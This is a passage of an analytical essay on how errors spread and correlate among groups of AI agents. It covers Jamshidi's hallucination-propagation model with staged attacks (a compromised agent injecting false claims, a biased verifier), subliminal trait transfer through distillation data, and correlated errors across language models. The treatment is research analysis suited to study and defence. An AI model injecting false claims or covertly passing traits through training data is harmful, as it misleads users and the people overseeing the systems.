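Jamshidi's study of hallucination, the confident production of false statements by a language model, is the closest of these to the coding agents. He splits each agent's answer into single factual claims and defines the agent's error rate H as the share of claims that are unsupported and incorrect. The errors of N agents then develop by

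Hᵢ in the next round = Pᵢ₁H₁ + Pᵢ₂H₂ + … + PᵢₙHₙ + new errors of agent i,

where n = N and Pᵢⱼ is the amount of agent j's error that agent i takes over. If the table P stays fixed, each round multiplies the old errors by P again. As in any system that updates in rounds, the old errors fade if every eigenvalue of P has a size below one. Jamshidi states this as a condition on the spectral radius, the largest of those sizes, which must be less than one.

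If two agents each pick up 60% of the other's error in every round, the spectral radius is 0.6 and old errors fade. The total error rate doesn't fall to zero if each agent also makes new mistakes. With 4 percentage points of new error per round, both agents settle at 10%, because 0.6 × 10 + 4 = 10. If they both start at 5%, their error rates double even though the system is stable.

In the experiment, six agents, two each from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's answers through a ring, a fully connected network or a network with hubs. Jamshidi also staged attacks, such as making one agent inject false claims or biasing the verifier that checked claims. Without an attack, the error rate stayed at about 0.6% in every round. With one compromised agent, it rose every round, from 8.2% in the first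 to 14.6% in the fifth.

Jamshidi interprets that rise as self-sustaining growth. But the increases shrink from 1.9 points to 1.2, whereas a spectral radius above one should eventually make them grow. A one-variable version of the equation, in which 87% of the error carries over and each round adds 3 points, matches all five figures to within 0.2 of a point, and it is stable, levelling off at about 23%. Five figures can't rule out other explanations, but they show no clear sign of instability. In the main comparison, the undefended group of six also had a lower overall error rate (11.8%) than a single agent (13.1%).

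The paper reports a "reproduction number", the average of the row totals of P, but never the spectral radius. It treats reproduction numbers above one as a sign of runaway error. The two measures can disagree completely about whether errors grow. If two of the six agents each pick up 1.2 times the other's error and the other four read no other agents, the reproduction number is 0.4, yet the pair's errors grow by 20% a round. If the six instead form a pipeline, where each agent reads only those before it and picks up half of each one's error, the reproduction number is 1.25, but the spectral radius is zero and any initial error disappears within six rounds.

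*Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, avoids this problem by basing its reproduction number on the spectral radius. It also describes a case where no such index works, in which speakers take up a word only after several exposures. A word with very few initial users then always dies out, though one with many may survive.

Other reported values are hard to reconcile with a fixed table. The reproduction number rises from 0.78 in runs of one round to 1.32 in runs of ten, whereas a fixed P would give the same value regardless of the number of rounds. A lone agent gets 0.34, even though it has no other agents to infect. The equation also contains a strong assumption about self-regulation. An agent's context holds its neighbours' last answers but not its own, so an agent cut off from the rest would return to its usual error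 rate after one round. Coding agents that keep their own notes might take far longer.

Errors can be treated as an outside disturbance, like a gust of wind, instead of as the state variable. Du and Chan (2026) treat hallucination this way in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models that help control machinery. Stability then means that limited errors have limited effects. This suits a single model supervising a machine, but it leaves out how one agent can use another's mistake as a source.

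### Correction in rounds

Jamshidi's condition concerns the size of the eigenvalues, while May's concerns their real parts. The difference comes from updating in rounds. Suppose a shared plan contains an estimate that is 10 days too long, and each agent removes 30% of the error it sees. If seven agents take turns, each reading the latest version, the error falls to 7 days, then 4.9, and is below one day after the last turn. If all seven read the same version and act at once, they remove 21 days, leaving the estimate 11 days too short. After the next round it is 12.1 days too long, and the error keeps growing. With six agents, the error would still change sign each round but would shrink.

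In continuous time, a correction weakens as the error disappears, so it never overshoots, however strong it is. When agents act in rounds, they cannot reduce a correction partway through a round, and a correction at rate *a* multiplies the deviation by 1 + *a*. The deviation therefore shrinks only if *a* is between −2 and 0. It shrinks with six agents, where *a* is −1.8, and grows with seven, where *a* is −2.1.

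The same lower limit appears inside a single model. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows how a deviation passes from layer to layer, treating each layer as a round. The deviation shrinks if the feedback λ lies between −2(1 + α) and 0. Here α, which must lie between −1 and 1, corresponds to the share of the last step's movement that carries over into the next. When α = 0, the lower limit is −2.

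Working agents rarely wait for one another, so strict rounds exaggerate the danger, but out-of-date information has much the same effect. Du and Chan describe models that respond to data already old by the time they answer, and whose last output stays in force until the next call. A developer could lower the risk by making agents re-read a file just before they change it. Jamshidi's equation can't represent overcorrection between agents because it builds P from probabilities, which are never negative. Its agents may or may not pass on errors, but they can't push one another too far the other way.

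### Whether models are forming species

If AI models were dividing into distinct kinds by themselves, those kinds might play the part of species. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that this is happening. They score each AI system's fitness on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements, and weight these scores differently by setting. A regulated European bank might put 0.35 on trust and 0.30 on compliance, while a Silicon Valley startup puts 0.45 on capability. Their first proposition is that when the weights differ enough, the best systems must differ too. They compare this to geographically separated animal populations and conclude that national AI systems are a mathematical necessity.

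The conclusion depends on the argument's assumptions. The weights are illustrative, and the paper leaves calibration against real data to future work. The proposition also needs a constant that makes the best system change whenever the weights change. If one available system scored highest on all four measures, it would be the best choice in every setting. In the paper's formula for fitness by model size, the compliance term doesn't depend on size. If a country put much more weight on compliance and reduced the other three weights in proportion, the best model size for it would therefore stay the same.

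Some of the paper's evidence suggests that models are similar. It calls the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, an "architectural monoculture", and reports that by late 2025 the leading laboratories' models were within about 10 points of one another on an index that combines dozens of capability tests. Equally capable models can still differ in other ways, so this doesn't refute the claim. But finding that different customers want different products is much weaker than finding speciation. To show speciation, someone would have to follow models in separate markets for several years and show that they keep diverging and that each does badly in the other's market.

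## Copying instead of breeding

Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. Models don't breed; a developer who wants another agent copies a file. A population of agents may therefore lack the variety that breeding produces. Whether this matters for May's result depends on how much variety remains among the copies and which of his premises requires it.

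### How traits pass from parent to offspring

A pike has 25 pairs of chromosomes and inherits one of each pair from each parent. When it makes an egg or sperm cell, the two chromosomes in each pair first swap stretches (recombination), and then one of the two goes into the cell. Even without the swaps, a single parent could produce over 33 million combinations. Mutations, which are mostly copying errors, add new variants whether or not they help the fish. Siblings therefore differ from each other and from both parents.

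New models come from old ones in several ways. The simplest is exact copying, where someone duplicates the file of weights. Every number stays the same, so errors don't build up even if people make copies of copies for years. The few thousand coding agents all started as exact copies.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains a copy of a model further on new data. Each step moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on that data, so the changes are not random like mutations. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common version that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, the correction is the product of two smaller tables, one 4,000 by r and the other r by 4,000, where r is the rank. At rank 8, the two smaller tables hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16 million in the full table.

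Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. No weights pass between them, and the two models can have different designs.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) likens it to sexual reproduction, but the likeness is loose. Animals pass on each gene more or less whole, so a rare variant can reappear unchanged in a grandchild. The simplest kind of merge averages the weights, so repeated merging shrinks the differences between models. In the 1860s, before it was known that genes don't blend, a critic of Darwin objected that inheritance by blending would use up variation in the same way.

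### Family trees of models

Merges are also much rarer than the other kinds of descent. Laufer and colleagues used the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to trace which models came from which. The family of IBM's granite-3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Five of the original model's 18 children were fine-tunes, and the other 13 were quantizations, which store the weights at lower precision. Only two of the 18 had children of their own. Some lineages on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

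The researchers treated each model's descriptive data on the site, such as its licence, task and languages, as its DNA. They measured similarity by how many terms two models shared, giving rare terms more weight. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs. Siblings fine-tuned from the same parent were also more like each other than like the parent. If mutations were random, siblings would be less like each other than like the parent, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. Siblings can end up closer only if they tend to change in the same direction. For example, a base model might list ten languages while most of its fine-tunes list only English.

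The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of 320,065 cases, and the task in 23%. A single ordering of the 20 most common licences, roughly from restrictive to permissive, matched the main direction of change for 132 of 140 pairs.

However, a developer can change a licence tag without changing the model's weights, so these rates don't measure how fast the models themselves mutate. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from software that fills in the descriptions automatically. The family trees are still useful to someone assembling a varied group of agents, because ten models with different names may all have the same ancestor. But descriptive data can't show whether siblings respond similarly to other agents.

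### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on distillation measure behaviour directly. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights. They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. From 30,000 continuations they removed any that broke the required format and kept 10,000. The researchers trained a student with the same base model as the teacher on those numbers, and a control student on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. They then asked both students to name their favourite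 animal.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the effect appeared for most of the ten animals, although students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was stronger for politicians. When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. A simple classifier barely distinguished the biased teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

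Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting point that teacher and student share. To illustrate, suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its answer to number questions is *a* + *b*, and its answer to a question about pandas is *a*. Training the teacher to like pandas moves *a* to 1, which also moves its number answer to 1. A student that starts from (0, 0) then learns to answer 1 on numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights equally because they affect the number answer equally, so it ends at *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student's panda answer has risen to 0.5 even though nobody trained it on pandas. In another model, whose panda answer was *a* − *b*, the same training would leave that answer at 0.

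In the general case, let J be the matrix of each weight's effect on each output for the number prompts. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small step Δ, its outputs differ by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step and the teacher's is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. So the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, though it may move the student only slightly closer.

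Researchers soon disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found instead that, with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer fell fairly steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference in these experiments, but needed far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also observed transfer with full fine-tuning, in the small model Pythia-160M. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, but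 a developer who trains every weight on a modest dataset should see much less of it.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much a shared origin matters. They compared versions of Pythia that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. In each comparison, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
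|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The last column leaves out the students that failed to beat the controls, so it overstates transfer in the lower rows. Cloud and colleagues had claimed that this kind of transfer needs a shared base model. In these results it also happens without one, but the effect is usually tiny.

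The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher from a different model then passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base. This signal is less hidden because it can include the probabilities of animal words. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from one such test, between Pythia models of different sizes, almost all of the transfer disappeared. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports *subliminal learning* in models that handle images, where its strength again depends on the model and the trait.

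The coding agents can't pick up traits from one another this way while they work, because reading a file doesn't change their weights. The effect matters if the developer trains the next model on their output, or tries to build a varied group by distilling several students from one teacher. Those students could share habits that nobody would find by inspecting the training data. The evidence so far is mostly about models' preferences for particular animals, and is far from showing that such students would treat one another's mistakes alike.

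### What differs between exact copies

Two agents with identical weights can still behave differently, partly because a language model usually samples each next word at random according to its probabilities. If every copy has a 10% chance of misreading an instruction and the draws are independent, about 100 of 1,000 agents will misread it, and the other 900 may notice the error. With no randomness and identical inputs, all 1,000 would do the same thing. But sampling doesn't change how an agent tends to respond to its neighbours. In May's terms, it adds random variation to the agents' deviations, the yᵢ, without changing the average influences in the interaction matrix.

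Context and memory create differences that last longer. An agent that has spent a week on database code has different notes from one that worked on the user interface. A developer can copy those notes into a new instance, whereas a pike's genes don't pass on what it has learned.

Tools can change the matrix itself, and so can different system prompts. An agent with a tool for running tests may catch a mistake that another agent builds on. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned student models on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, "wolf" appeared in 97.9% of these students' answers under that prompt and in 0.9% when the prompt called the model Qwen, although the weights were the same. Training had tied the preference to one prompt, so most changes of prompt will probably matter less.

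Such differences can decide whether a group is stable. In the earlier group of a hundred copies, a shared error grew because each agent's ten links of +0.15 added up to 1.5, more than its self-regulation of 1. If the developer prompts each agent to check two of its ten sources critically, and this changes those two links to −0.15, the total falls to 0.9. The shared error then slowly fades because the total is less than 1.

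So varying the prompts can provide some of the protection that genetic variation does, but only against faults that depend on the prompt. If a certain file format makes the model misread numbers under every prompt, giving the agents different prompts won't help.

### The corn blight of 1970

American maize had this kind of problem in 1970, when most of the crop shared one weakness despite differing in many other genes. Companies make hybrid seed by crossing two inbred lines, and they have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. In the 1960s companies saved this labour by using mother plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which kept them from producing working pollen. Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains a little DNA that a maize plant gets from its mother, so every hybrid from such a mother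 carried the Texas type. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of the American crop had it.

The first warning in Wisconsin came from a different disease, yellow leaf blight. In a history from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), a researcher recalls fields where the mother plants were badly blighted and the father plants hardly at all. He and a colleague then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm, and only the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible.

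Southern corn leaf blight, caused by another fungus, had been a minor disease in the United States. According to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, a new strain, race T, appeared in the Philippines in 1961 and reached the Corn Belt in 1969. Race T makes a toxin to which plants with Texas cytoplasm are particularly sensitive. According to Webgrower's *corn panic*, it spread in 1970 from southern Florida in February to all of Florida and most of Mississippi by 18 June. The wind then carried its spores north during an unusually warm, wet season.

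Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1.0 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates about 16%, or roughly $8 billion in current terms. Even if plants with Texas cytoplasm suffered the whole loss, they lost less than a fifth of their yield on average.

Weather explains part of the gap between the number of plants at risk and the damage. In Florida, Schenck and Stelter found that blight became severe after several nights in a row at 20 °C or warmer, with the air saturated for at least six hours, and that it was worse and spread faster on hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. County figures in *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) show yields far below expectation in the southeast, but normal or good yields in the northern and western Corn Belt. The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed companies could go back to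 normal cytoplasm, which still existed.

The banana export trade was built on a single clone, Gros Michel, which growers multiply from underground stems instead of seed. *Worse Comes to Worst* (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015) describes how infected planting material kept carrying Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus, into new plantations, leading to the collapse of Gros Michel by the 1960s. The industry switched to Cavendish, a resistant group of near-identical clones. *Comparative analysis uncovers the limitations of current molecular detection methods* reports that Cavendish now accounts for over 95% of exports. Another strain of the fungus, itself a single clone, has since destroyed Cavendish plantations in several countries.

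Smallholders in Costa Rica and Nicaragua still grow Gros Michel bananas among coffee plants, sometimes with shade trees. *Agroforestry leads to shifts within the gammaproteobacterial microbiome of banana plants* notes reports of less disease in these mixed plantings. A clone's surroundings can evidently matter a good deal, as can an agent's prompt and tools.

### Lakes, fields and groups of copies

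Clones are common in the wild too. Bacteria divide into near-identical cells, and one aspen in Utah has spread into a stand of tens of thousands of genetically identical trunks. Copying therefore does not distinguish AI systems from living things. A better contrast is between groups of AI copies and wild communities of many species.

In a lake, the most similar individuals belong to the same species, and an ecologist gives each species a single row in the interaction matrix. May's analysis would therefore be unchanged if every pike were a clone, as long as the species still differed from one another. When an analyst gives each AI instance its own row, the similarity is between rows, and in this respect the population is more like a maize field than a lake.

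The maize blight came from outside and attacked a weakness the plants shared. It is not evidence about whether the plants' effects on one another were stable, so it doesn't confirm or refute May. It does show that a population can vary in thousands of genes and still suffer together because of a weakness its members share.

Copying doesn't affect most of May's premises. A group of copies, like a group of unrelated models, may or may not have an equilibrium, and it can update continuously or in rounds. Copies with similar jobs probably damp their own errors about equally well, so they fit May's assumption of equal self-regulation better than the species in a lake do. Fixed weights also help keep the rules the same during a disturbance. Starting new copies partway through would add rows to the matrix, but so would starting instances of an unrelated model.

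Copying makes it less likely that interactions are independent draws with a mean of zero, as May assumed, but doesn't rule it out. A developer could flip a coin for each link to decide whether the agent reading a note is told to trust or doubt its source. The resulting matrix could meet May's condition even though all the agents had the same weights. But the developer will probably give every agent the same instructions for handling notes. The copies will then tend to respond in the same direction, so their influences won't cancel.

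The developer can check this by planting the same small mistake in the notes of a few hundred agents and counting how many correct it and how many build on it. If most of them react the same way, May's formula is the wrong one to use. Replacing half the copies with another company's model would help only if that model reacts differently, and separate training doesn't guarantee that it will.

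## Shared training data and correlated errors

Two systems have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same cases more often than a baseline that assumes independence predicts. Several research groups have found a lot of overlap in the errors of separately trained language models. How much of that overlap counts as correlation depends on the baseline, and the groups disagree about which baseline is right.

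### Programs written apart

Engineers encountered correlated errors long before language models existed. To make critical software more reliable, some had several teams write the same program separately and then combined the programs' outputs by vote, assuming that the teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They worked from the same specification and did not collaborate.

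Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions of the program on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

The students had shared no code, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made equivalent mistakes there. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically that if some inputs are more likely than others to cause errors for any programmer, versions written without contact will fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest.

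Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan brought the worry to machine learning in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own fallible judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Using the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, but the two firms together may hire worse people than if both had relied on their own judgement, even without any dramatic failure of the algorithm. This is because the second firm has to take the next name on the shared list, whereas using its own judgement would give it an independent ranking of the remaining applicants.

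*Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for such effects in commercial systems. It compared systems that do the same job, using 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found that some people were misclassified by every system. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly.

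### Counting shared wrong answers

The share of questions on which two models give the same answer mostly measures how accurate they are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80% of questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

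"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, where questions have four options, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate.

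These figures are easy to misread without the random rate. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about groups of AI agents, quotes the 60% without the 33% random rate and attributes the 60% to "over 350 LLMs", although it comes from the 71 models on HELM.

Some models are almost the same despite having different names. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

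In a regression on pairs of models, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to how often two models agreed in their errors on Hugging Face and 2 points on HELM. Having the same architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face, where developers usually disclose architectures. After controlling for these factors, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed in their errors more often than two average models did, by 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on Hugging Face.

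Better models make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. One reason could be that they answer the easy questions correctly, and the questions they still get wrong have a tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options as equal, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

The researchers also used strong models to judge weaker ones. The judge's own answers served as the answer key, so a weaker model got a point whenever it shared one of the judge's mistakes. Judges therefore overrated the weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. This result is more relevant to the coding agents than exam scores are, because an agent that would have made a mistake itself is less able to correct it in another agent's notes. Shared errors could lead agents to build on one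 another's mistakes even when they run on different models. The marking in this experiment was mechanical, though, and an agent that checks a note before using it may do better.

In settings without an answer key, models can also agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The researchers point out that some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the models' agreement was not an error.

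### Forecasting errors

Different models' errors can correlate even in forecasts of real events, where there is no list of tempting wrong options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across the three pairs of models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Because the models might have seen some outcomes in training, he removed 154 questions that all three got right with extreme confidence, and the mean barely changed. He concludes that the three models work like a single forecaster with some noise.

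That conclusion is too strong, because the definition of error builds in a large correlation. Suppose two programs ignore the question and each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve as yes. Both errors contain the same outcome, which has a variance of 1/4, and each contains its own random forecast, which has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the errors is then

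(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two programs with nothing in common would thus show almost the same correlation as the three language models. The models don't behave like such programs, since they forecast far better, but their correlation of 0.77 is still weak evidence of a shared fault. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research rather than from the people who answered these questions. Correlating the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would be more informative. The résumé study has a similar problem when it correlates the models' departures from human ratings, because any quirk in a human rating affects the departures of both models being compared.

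Better evidence for a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also asked whether people have picked up the models' biases. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted. They moved slightly in that direction, but also towards the true outcomes. After he allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to defer to these models, since their squared error was about half that of the best model.

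Spiro also sorted the questions into five topics. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated events most in roughly the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that the models learned human biases from human writing, but five data points are weak evidence, and the resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release.

All these figures can be compared with those for copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the right-or-wrong records of agents running on the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. If N equally good forecasters have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At ρ = 0.68, ten agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.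 Even among copies, part of the correlation could come from the questions, since any group of forecasters will do worse on hard ones.

### What counts as independent

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the most serious objection to these measurements. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, they argue that a measured excess of agreement depends on two choices by the analyst: the null model, which states how independent models would behave, and the set of models and questions. Garg and Raghavan helped to start the field, Garg as a co-author of the 2025 study of correlated errors and Raghavan as a co-author of the 2021 paper on hiring.

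A small example shows how much the null model can matter. Two models answer 200 questions, and each gets 140 right, or 70%. If each model had a 70% chance of success on every question, independently of the other, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 × 200 = 98 questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 18. Suppose they are actually both right on 108 and both wrong on 28. They then agree on 136 questions, 20 more than the 116 the null model predicts.

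Now suppose that 100 of the questions are easy and 100 are hard, and that each model gets 90 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones right. If their errors are independent within each group, both models would be right on 81 easy and 25 hard questions, and both would be wrong on 1 easy and 25 hard questions.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 108 | 28 | 136 |
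| Expected from accuracy alone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Expected from accuracy and difficulty | 106 | 26 | 132 |

The excess falls from 20 questions to 4. Subtracting each model's success rates on easy and hard questions lowers the correlation between the two records from 0.24 to 0.06.

Tempting options have the same effect on the measure that covers only questions both models get wrong. If one of three wrong options draws 75% of all mistakes and the others draw 12.5% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time when both are wrong. That is almost exactly the HELM average, even though the only link between the models is that both tend to choose the same wrong option.

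Jo and colleagues made this kind of correction on updated versions of both leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of results. A model is more likely to answer correctly if it is more able or the question is easier. They treated each answer option as a separate item so that they could also estimate which wrong options are tempting. They then measured how strongly the errors this fit left unexplained correlated between each pair of models. On HELM, the correlations shrank drastically, and some that had been strongly positive became slightly negative.

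This doesn't establish independence, because Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model fits it. For example, an analyst can sort the questions into bins by exactly which models got them right. Each model's result is then fixed within a bin, so no correlation remains, even if all the models are copies of one another. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance, and for stated reasons, which kinds of agreement the null model may account for.

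The choice of models can also hide a correlation. When Jo and colleagues fitted their null model to OpenAI's models alone, those models looked almost unrelated, although they probably share a good deal of data and methods. OpenAI's models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the null model treated those questions as very easy or very hard. The correlation appeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which failed on different questions. Similarly, 40 random forests (a standard type of prediction program) that predicted people's incomes seemed independent until the researchers added other types of program to the comparison.

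The proprietary and open models in HELM may all come from similar training methods, and Jo and colleagues think it's impossible to determine from the HELM data whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence. The Hugging Face data are clearer, because the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families rather than the subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that these models share errors beyond what difficulty explains.

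Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also found an excess after allowing for tempting options. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement, the remaining excess averaged about 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how alike the two models were. But their main formula uses each model's overall error rate, so a question that nearly every model gets wrong can still add to the excess, as in the example with 200 questions.

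Tieman and Markou's measure of similarity could be useful in itself. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed two models' responses together, as one would compress a file. The less extra space the second response takes, the more patterns it shares with the first. They then subtracted the part that comes from using the same characters equally often. The pairs whose writing differed most had about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but it held on all ten benchmarks after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. A developer could run this test without access to the models' weights, but Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a team of models chosen this way makes fewer joint mistakes.

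The objection about baselines is sound, but the "difficulty" to be subtracted is ambiguous. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat the same false claim about a drug. A question about that drug will be hard for every model trained on the web, but easy for a pharmacist. Subtracting its difficulty would remove the effect of shared data that the measurement was meant to find. The choice of null model also doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know how often both models fail, which in the example is on 28 of 200 questions.

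The right remedy depends on why the models make the same mistake. If the question is hard, adding another model trained in the same general way won't help much, and the agents need a way to check their work, such as running tests. If the mistake comes from shared training data, a model trained on different data might not make it.

### Separating the causes

None of these measurements isolates the effect of shared training data. Spiro suggests that his models are similar because they were trained on overlapping internet text, were fine-tuned in similar ways on human preferences, and all three use the transformer design, but he leaves separating these causes to later work. The company effect that Kim and colleagues found mixes the effects of shared data, methods and possibly weights. The architecture effect is also hard to interpret, because many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned from the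 same few base models and so share an ancestor as well as a design.

Models may also grow alike by training on one another's text, either because a developer distils one model into another or because the web now contains so much model-written text. The hidden preferences described earlier pass mainly between models with a common origin, but a plainly stated mistake passes to any model trained to imitate the text. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require training pairs of models that differ in one respect at a time, as Tang and colleagues did for preferences with the small Pythia models.

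Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied groups of models that repeatedly train on their own output. Each group had 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, which began as copies of one small pretrained model, either OPT-125m or GPT2. The researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group and fine-tuned each on its share. Every model then wrote continuations of text passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled these continuations and divided them equally among the models as training data for the next round. They ran ten rounds in all.

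Hodel and West scored the models by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The single model was best at the start, because it had all the data, but it soon got much worse. The 16 models started badly, with a sixteenth of the data each, but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the groups of four did best with both types of model. When they used a version of OPT with 350 million weights instead of 125 million, the best number of models rose to 16, the largest they tried. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

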